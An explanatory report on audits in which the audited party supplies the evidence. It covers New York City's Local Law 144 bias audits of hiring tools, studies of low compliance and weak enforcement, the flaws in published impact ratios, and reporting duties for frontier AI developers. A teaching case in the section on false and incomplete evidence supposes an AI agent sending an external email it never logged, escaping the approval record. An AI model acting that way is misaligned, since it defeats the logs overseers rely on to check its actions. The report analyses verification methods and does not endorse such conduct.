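# Audit Evidence That AI Companies and Employers Supply About Themselves

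## What it means for an audited party to supply the evidence

In an audit, a qualified party examines evidence to check whether an organisation's statements about itself are accurate, or whether the organisation meets a given standard. Accountants audit company books, and in recent years researchers, regulators and consultancies have begun to audit artificial intelligence (AI). AI auditors may check whether a hiring program passes over women, or whether a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. The audited organisation usually supplies much of the evidence. It may decide whether an audit happens, hand over the data, run the tests itself and choose what the public reads.

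The word "audit" covers a wide range of practices in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. They want third parties to do both, with access to information that companies keep private. Much of current AI auditing falls short of that. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how AI components work together in a larger system, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents specified no auditor role.

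### Who claims, who measures, who judges

An employer might claim that the program it uses to read résumés and pick applicants to interview treats men and women alike. Somebody produces evidence for the claim by counting how many men and women applied and how many of each were picked. Somebody then judges whether the count supports the claim. Similarly, a company might claim that its new general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be of no real use to a bioterrorist. In that case the company may both produce and judge the evidence itself, with its staff running the tests and its managers deciding whether the results are good enough.

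The audited party is the employer, software vendor or AI developer whose system or conduct is being examined. An outside evaluator is a separate person or organization that tests the system or checks the audited party's claims. Audit evidence is the data, test results, records and statements used to reach the audit's conclusion, whether or not they favor the audited party. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, counts both information that supports management's assertions and information that contradicts them.

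Accounting standards have long separated these jobs. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of matters other than past accounts, comes with a framework that requires at least three separate parties: one responsible for the thing under examination, a practitioner who examines it, and the users who rely on the report. The responsible party can be one of the users but not the only one. The standard allows two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the responsible party, measures the subject, and the practitioner judges whether the result is free of material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.

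A New York bias audit looks like a direct engagement because the auditor calculates the figures, but the auditor works from the employer's records. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the results has done the measuring part of an attestation engagement, but nobody independently checks those measurements unless the developer brings in an outsider.

### The choices that shape the evidence

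Before anyone judges the evidence, somebody has already made a series of choices about it, in roughly this order.

1. Whether to audit. New York City requires audits of certain automated hiring tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded to it. AI developers have considerable influence over when an outside assessment takes place, as Brundage and colleagues observe.
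2. Which system. Two New York employers can run an identical program and only one of them need an audit, because coverage depends on how much weight the program's output carries in the decision. A developer can test the bare model, the finished product with its search tools and safety filters, or a version that only its own staff use.
3. Which data. An employer might hand over records from every office, or from one region and one year. The city has no specific rule on the point, though its official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), asks that the audit explain any such limit. For a model, the test questions play the part of the data, and the developer writes or selects them.
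4. Which test. The New York rules fix the minimum arithmetic, a comparison of the rates at which demographic groups get through. A developer testing its own model has far more room. It picks the tasks, the pass mark and the amount of elicitation, meaning the effort spent on drawing out the most the model can do.
5. Which results to publish. A New York employer posts a summary and keeps the underlying records. In the case of AI models, Brundage and colleagues complain, public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.
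6. Who may check. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed their circumstances. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for the safeguards on the process, such as how the company chose and paid them. These scores measure disclosure only. A report with a zero may describe an excellent test, but its readers have no means of knowing.

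Later choices in an audit cannot correct earlier ones. If the records cover only the employer's Manhattan office, an auditor can calculate every rate correctly and publish every figure and still learn nothing about the Brooklyn office.

### Three arrangements

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, wherever enough of it exists. An employer that has used the résumé program for three years therefore gathers its applicant records from that period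 and gives them to an auditor it has hired. The auditor calculates the results, and the employer posts the summary. If the results suggest bias, Local Law 144 itself requires no particular response, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In the second arrangement, the company that sells the program commissions the audit. In an example from the department's rules, an employer that wants to screen résumés asks the vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor records it has collected from several employers, covering 1,390 men and 1,181 women. The employer may rely on the result to meet its duty under Local Law 144 only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The two hiring arrangements therefore overlap in law, but they differ in who gathers the evidence, and a vendor can use that evidence to sell its product. The vendor also doesn't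 carry the legal risk, because the department's guidance makes the employer alone responsible for the audit.

In the third arrangement, an AI developer tests its own model before releasing it. Its staff choose and run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They then interpret the scores and describe them in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Outside evaluators sometimes take part. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed. But developers typically grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they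 judge whether a product is too risky to release while competing to release it. Several of these writers work at organisations that test models for developers, and so have an interest in more outside auditing, but the conflict is evident without relying on their account.

| | Audit under Local Law 144 | Audit that a vendor commissions | Developer's test of its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | The employer, once it accepts that the law covers its tool | The vendor, at a customer's request or on its own initiative | The developer |
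| Who supplies the data | The employer, from its applicant records | The vendor, from its customers' records | The developer, which holds the model and selects the tasks |
| Who runs the test | An independent auditor | An independent auditor, if New York employers are to rely on it | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who pays | The employer | The vendor | The developer |
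| Who publishes | The employer, in a summary on its website | The vendor if it wishes; an employer relying on the audit must post or link to a summary | The developer, in its model report |
| Who can impose a penalty | The city: up to $500 for a first violation, $500 to $1,500 for each later one | The city, against the employer and not the vendor | Depends on the jurisdiction; a purely voluntary test carries none |

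The row on penalties makes the hiring arrangements look stricter than they have been. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective".

New York at least requires a separate auditor, whereas a developer can test its own model without one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), ranks self-review lowest, followed by a second team in the same organisation, a separate organisation that the audited party pays, and a third party such as a regulator or insurer. The protocol separately grades the evidence and whether the auditor shares its technical underpinnings with the system it audits, and the audit as a whole gets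 the lowest of the three grades. If the same rule were applied to hiring, an audit by someone with no ties to the employer could be graded no higher than the records the employer supplied.

### Why outsiders cannot do without the audited party

Outside evaluators depend on the audited party for much of the evidence. Only the employer, or a vendor storing data for it, knows who applied and who got through. The department's guidance rules out inferred demographic data in a bias audit, so an auditor can't use a list of names to guess each applicant's sex and ethnicity. An auditor can use test data, which comes from outside the tool's real use, only where too few real records exist. The employer may depend on the vendor in turn, since according to *Null Compliance* neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the program's inner workings.

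The developer of an advanced model holds nearly everything an auditor would need: the model itself, its training history, the versions in use inside the company, and the people who know how to get the best out of it. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon would help someone trying to make one. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements draw on deep inside access but lack credibility, and that outsiders, who may be free of conflicts of interest, often don't have the access to assess the risk.

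As a remedy, the paper proposes a scale of four assurance levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and regards levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. It also says that inside knowledge does not guarantee competence. Cohesive teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, which is one reason to bring in outsiders even when nobody suspects dishonesty.

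### What a bank adds to a financial audit

Financial auditors also depend on evidence from the party they audit, because the client keeps the books. Their standards therefore limit how much they can rely on what the client tells them. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, an auditor who uses company-produced information must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. The auditor also cannot conclude that a control works from the staff's answers alone.

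Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, an auditor should check a company's cash with evidence from outside the company, either by confirming balances with the third party that holds the money or by looking directly at that party's information. The auditor selects the items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies. If a bank's reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. The auditor also may not use an intermediary whose safeguards the client could override.

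All of this works because the bank keeps a second record of the same money for its own purposes. No one routinely keeps a second record of a hiring program's rejections or of the answers a model gave in a developer's laboratory. An auditor can still check the company's files for consistency, but has no outside party to ask for confirmation.

### False evidence and incomplete evidence

Evidence can mislead because it is false or because something is missing from it, and safeguards against falsehood do little about gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with a teaching case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Digital signatures, and codes that link each entry in the agent's log to the one before, can reveal whether anybody has altered the entries, but not whether the agent sent an email it never logged.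 To find such an email, the auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of the mail gateway through which every external message must pass.

The case also shows that the firm's claim is easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated email without the required approval is enough to contradict it, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting it requires proof that the records include every email from the period and that each one had the required approval. Without that proof, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, however many approved emails the firm can produce.

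Readers can sometimes detect false figures by checking whether a summary's tables agree. In the department's worked example for New York, one table lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 were selected. Another table, which divides the groups by sex, lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, 395 people in all, of whom 172 were selected. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections. The discrepancy matters because the selection rate is 50% in the first table and about 44% in the second. These figures are fictional, but a reader could find the same mistake in a real summary by comparing the tables, though that would not reveal applicants whom a vendor left out of both.

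In accounting, an omission can be as serious as a false entry. The IAASB's standard counts it as a misstatement, and as a material one if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. AI reporting has no equally settled rule, and Staufer and colleagues warn that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead when a report is selective. A developer might test its model under five set-ups, get a worrying result from one and publish only the other four. Every published number would be accurate, and a second laboratory could rerun those four tests and get the same scores, but readers would still not know about the worrying result.

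## Who must produce an audit and who checks that it exists

A New York employer needs a bias audit only if its software counts as an automated employment decision tool, which depends partly on how heavily its staff rely on the software. Outsiders rarely know how heavily they rely on it. Laws on advanced AI models mostly use triggers that are easier to see from outside, such as the computing power used to train a model, so a missing report on a well-known chatbot is easier to notice than a missing bias audit.

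### When a hiring tool falls under the law

Local Law 144 applies to computational processes, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issue a "simplified output" such as a score or a recommendation. It covers them only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment in screening people for a job or a promotion. It does not cover junk-mail filters or spreadsheets.

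The City of New York's rules narrow the definition further. They cover a program only if a computer helped choose what it looks at and how much each item counts, so a scoring formula whose weights a recruiter set by hand needs no audit. Software that searches a bank of old résumés and invites people to apply also needs no audit, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must be located at an office in the city, at least part time, or be a remote job based at an office there.

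Under the rules, a tool is considered to "substantially assist or replace" judgment only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that other evidence supports.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a résumé score, a written test and a recruiter's rating. The employer needs an audit if the résumé score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally and the résumé score never overrules the others. A rejected applicant would have no way to tell which case applied.

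Actual practice is harder to determine than these percentages suggest. A company's written policy might call the score advisory while a busy recruiter reads only the applications at the top of the list. Under the rules, that recruiter is probably relying on the output alone, so the company would need an audit, but someone would have to watch the recruiter work to discover this. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law doesn't have to tell the city or explain why.

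### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

The best early evidence of how employers used this freedom comes from *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents the law requires. The researchers started with 568 employers, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with the country's top 100 internship providers. They removed businesses far from New York and drew 391 at random from the rest.

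The students trained for an hour and then acted as job seekers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for a bias audit report and for the notice telling candidates that an automated tool will assess them. The researchers checked whatever the students found and discarded other kinds of documents.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
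|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Some employers had posted the same report as other customers of their vendor, so there were only 13 distinct reports among the 18.

The count has some weaknesses. Firms that hire Cornell graduates tend to offer professional jobs, so the study is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. For their own protection, the students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They may also have missed some documents on the websites. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and the replies revealed two more audit reports. But a job seeker would have had the same trouble finding documents. Students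 who failed to find one had often clicked through 17 or more pages before giving up.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had moved away from such tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

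### Why a missing report proves little

It would be natural to read the study as finding that 95% of employers broke the law, but its data can't support that. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer uses no automated tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
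- It has had the audit done and is keeping the results private to limit its legal risk.
- It sends the notice by email or post.
- It has published the document somewhere hard to find.

Some of these employers have done nothing wrong and others are breaking the law, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this null compliance, a term that describes what the public knows about an employer rather than a middle ground between obeying the law and breaking it.

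Null compliance also makes it impossible to estimate how many employers obey the law. If only 20 of the 391 employers had tools covered by the law, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Some of the 18 employers may also have published an audit out of caution when they didn't need one. One posted its report beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

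The penalties give an employer that is unsure whether it needs an audit little reason to publish one. Each day of using a tool without an audit is a separate violation, and the researchers calculate that these penalties total at most $547,500 a year. Failures to notify candidates count separately. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might give the plaintiff evidence. An employer that reads the definition narrowly, and so never commissions an audit, avoids that risk.

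### How the city looked for violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. Its guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. A candidate would normally learn about an automated tool from the employer's notice, so candidates who were sent no notice are the least able to give these details, even though they have the most to complain about.

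Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a City Council committee that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city had provided no new resources when it passed the law. She said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

Six months later the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of those test calls were sent to the wrong place instead of the department. One caller was told to take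 the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The state's auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The gap is large, even though nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations and a single company may account for several. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but it had used neither.

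Timko and Schmidt note that the department took the names of the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company under review had therefore already accepted, at least in public, that it should post something. The review could find faults in existing audits, but not employers that should have had an audit and didn't.

The two accounts of the law disagree about whether the department could have looked for such employers. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The text of the law favors the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers bring any action needed to correct a violation, without requiring a complaint.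 But it doesn't specify how the department should discover violations, and it doesn't require employers to hand over a list of their tools.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and wider use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

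But the department declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Those refusals undercut the claim about evidence, because with a broken helpline and no search for employers that disclosed nothing, the department would have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if it was common.

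### A more aggressive agency in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases through April, none of which concerned Local Law 144. The cases include a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment, with over $2.2 million in civil penalties, against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees.

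The department may still turn its attention to hiring software. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's areas of scrutiny and reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. Both organizations are writing for businesses that might pay for legal advice, so they have reason to stress the danger, but the department does have the new money and staff.

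More staff would help with complaints and with the quality of published audits, but would not change the definition of a covered tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic and automated decision tools affect employees.

Laws in Connecticut and Illinois may cover more employers than New York's, but neither requires employers to audit their tools for bias or produce figures. Connecticut's new law, due to take effect in October 2027, applies where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, as Washington Legal Foundation explains. That is broader than New York's test, since a factor can be substantial without outweighing all the others. The law requires notice to candidates, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Illinois has required notice since January 2026,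 but in June it postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

### What AI developers must report

Laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model of this size or substantially modify an old one. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an outside assessment, so a developer can report that no outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

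Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Like California's law, it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

The European Union goes further on that point. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and to bring in independent evaluators. They may go without the evaluators if the model is similar to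 one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing those duties with fines.

| | What triggers the duty | Who can see that it applies | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (in force) | How much weight the employer gives a tool's output | The employer | Required |
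| California's SB 53 (in force) | Training computation, revenue and the release of a model | The developer; outsiders can see the release and estimate the rest | Not required, but the developer must disclose its extent |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Much the same | Not required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Training computation and placing a model on the market | Much the same | Required of the Code's signatories, with exceptions |

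An AI developer cannot avoid these laws by claiming that it gives its own model little weight. Its product is on sale, and anyone can see whether a report came with it. This removes most of the null compliance that the Cornell students encountered.

Developers still judge whether a new version is a substantial modification, and outsiders cannot see a model that only the company's staff use. SB 53 addresses the second problem by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public doesn't receive them. Even when outsiders can easily tell that a report is required, a developer in California can meet its duty with tests that only its own staff ran.

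### Late and missing model reports

Before these duties took effect, developers published model reports under their own policies and public promises, and several reports were late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it described as an experimental release, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety-testing commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, in August.

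OpenAI released its deep research tool to paying customers in February 2025, about three weeks before it published the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none would follow because the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 added little risk. But it decided for itself that the model was exempt, as did the 23 employers who told Consumer Reports that Local Law 144 did not apply to them, and nobody could overrule OpenAI as long as reporting was voluntary.

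These cases were easy to document because the releases were public and dated. A delay matters even when the report is thorough, because by the time it appears people are using the model and the developer has decided that it is safe enough. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. Calling a release experimental would not obviously exempt it if the public can use the model.

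### Federal proposals

Congress has considered requiring outside audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A fixed schedule would prevent developers from choosing when they are audited. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate House bill later that month would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would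 Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is a narrower bill that carries over Obernolte and Trahan's audit plan from the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require model cards, independent audits and incident reporting, with requirements scaled to the developer's size, under uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

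A company that would face the audits supports the idea, which shows that it is no longer far-fetched, but that support has not led to a vote. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

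## How the figures in a New York bias audit are produced

Once an employer accepts that Local Law 144 covers its tool and hires an auditor, the required calculation is simple division. The results depend much more on which applicants the auditor counts and on what counts as success. The fullest evidence on both comes from *Auditing the Audits* (2025), for which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months.

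### Selection rates and impact ratios

Many tools decide which applicants move forward. For these, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants the tool selects. In an example from *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get interviews, so their selection rate is 40%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If the highest rate were 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women would be 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8.

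The auditor makes this comparison between men and women, among seven racial and ethnic groups, and among the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. That makes 23 ratios for each tool. The categories come from the EEO-1, the form employers use to report the makeup of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces civil rights law in the workplace.

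In the worked example in the city's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool picks 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.979. It picks 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, but there are only 17 of them and the tool picks seven. If it picked one more, their ratio would be 0.90.

Readers tend to compare such figures with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that the city's method of calculating selection rates is generally consistent with the guidelines. But the city adopted the guidelines'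 calculation but not their threshold, so even a ratio of 0.3 satisfies Local Law 144.

Being selected can count against an applicant. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, has a tool that flags suspected plagiarism, so the "most selected" group is the one it flags most often. A low impact ratio means the tool flags a group relatively rarely. Gerchick and colleagues had to exclude this tool and a similar one from their analysis of impact ratios.

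### Tools that give scores

Other tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. The auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The city's first draft of the rule compared average scores instead, as Holistic AI, a company that conducts bias audits, described in its comments on the proposal. If one group averages 60 and another 50, the ratio is 0.83, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.94 without changing anyone's rank. Comparing each score with the median avoids this defect.

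Measuring at the median is a problem because few employers use it as their cut-off. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 from group A and five from group B.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
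|---|---|---|---|
| Sample median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 scores | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The auditor has followed the rule exactly, but the summary omits the second row. The summary can also overstate a disparity, if many members of one group score just below the median but the group does as well as any other near the top. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would cover whatever cut-off an employer chose.

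Tied scores cause a further problem because only people who score strictly above the median count as passing. If a tool rates applicants from one to five stars and the median is four, an applicant with four stars counts as failing, even if the employer interviews everyone with four or more.

### Real records, test data and pooled data

An auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit" (*§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, Rules of the City of New York). The phrase is odd, since statisticians apply "significant" to a difference between groups rather than to an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves the auditor to judge whether there is enough historical data.

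The department hasn't set standards for test data either. It asks only that the summary describe where the data came from and explain why the auditor didn't use historical data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used.

Two audits produced the required figures from test data that gave readers no reason to believe the tools were fair. In one, the applicants were fictional and their scores came from a standard Python function for generating random numbers. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough fictional applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, no matter how the tool treats real people. The other audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

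Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute some of its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. Suppose one employer uses a tool with a strict cut-off and selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. Other customers of the same vendor select 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and about 48% for women, a ratio of 0.96, which the strict employer can post on its website.

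Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at none of the employers. The department's guidance allows companies to share an audit even if they used the tool to fill different types of job. For example, a warehouse might accept 60% of applicants and a law firm 20%, each treating men and women identically. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the law firm, then 52 of the 100 men are accepted but only 28 of the 100 women, so the pooled ratio of the women's acceptance rate to the men's is 0.54. A reader needs the figures for each job to tell this case from real unfairness, but Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

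### Groups under 2% of the data

The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception to the final rule after public comments, and it addresses a real problem, because ratios for very small groups can vary widely. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for the omission and the group's size and selection or scoring rate, so a determined reader can calculate the missing ratio. In the city's own example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the 17 Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit it.

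A percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to analyze. In the city's example of a scoring tool, which rates 168 applicants for "culture fit", four applicants are Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor can't drop them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate. Ten of the 14 combined groups have impact ratios below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women, of whom three out of 12 scored above the median. In groups this small, one person's score can change the ratio substantially.

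The opposite happens in large samples. A summary on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, covering an assessment sold by the vendor Harver, lists 2,440 applicants of two or more races and marks their impact ratio "N/A". This group is far larger than the entire "culture fit" example, but it is under 2% of the applicants in the comparison by race. The tool selected 52.7% of them and 59.0% of Black applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.89. The summary's color scale marks ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 in yellow, for "Evidence of Bias above legal threshold".

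In practice, Gerchick and colleagues found, the exception often removed the ratios for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Two of the six were at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring software. The team collected 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The team published the results as a single dataset, along with their code, so skeptics can redo the analysis.

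Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three of them accounted for more than half. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of the ratios in the first 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. Both findings can be right, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. This calculation is rough, since the same applicants appear in several tables of a real audit and the ratios therefore aren't independent.

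All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

54% of the audits contained a ratio above one, which should be impossible because the rule divides by the highest rate. Most of these audits were DCI's work on tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, and DCI combined its data in a way that sometimes made the comparator a group without the highest rate. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The choice of comparator can change a ratio substantially. If a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large one 50% and a third 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 under the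 city's rule but 0.90 if the auditor ignores the small group.

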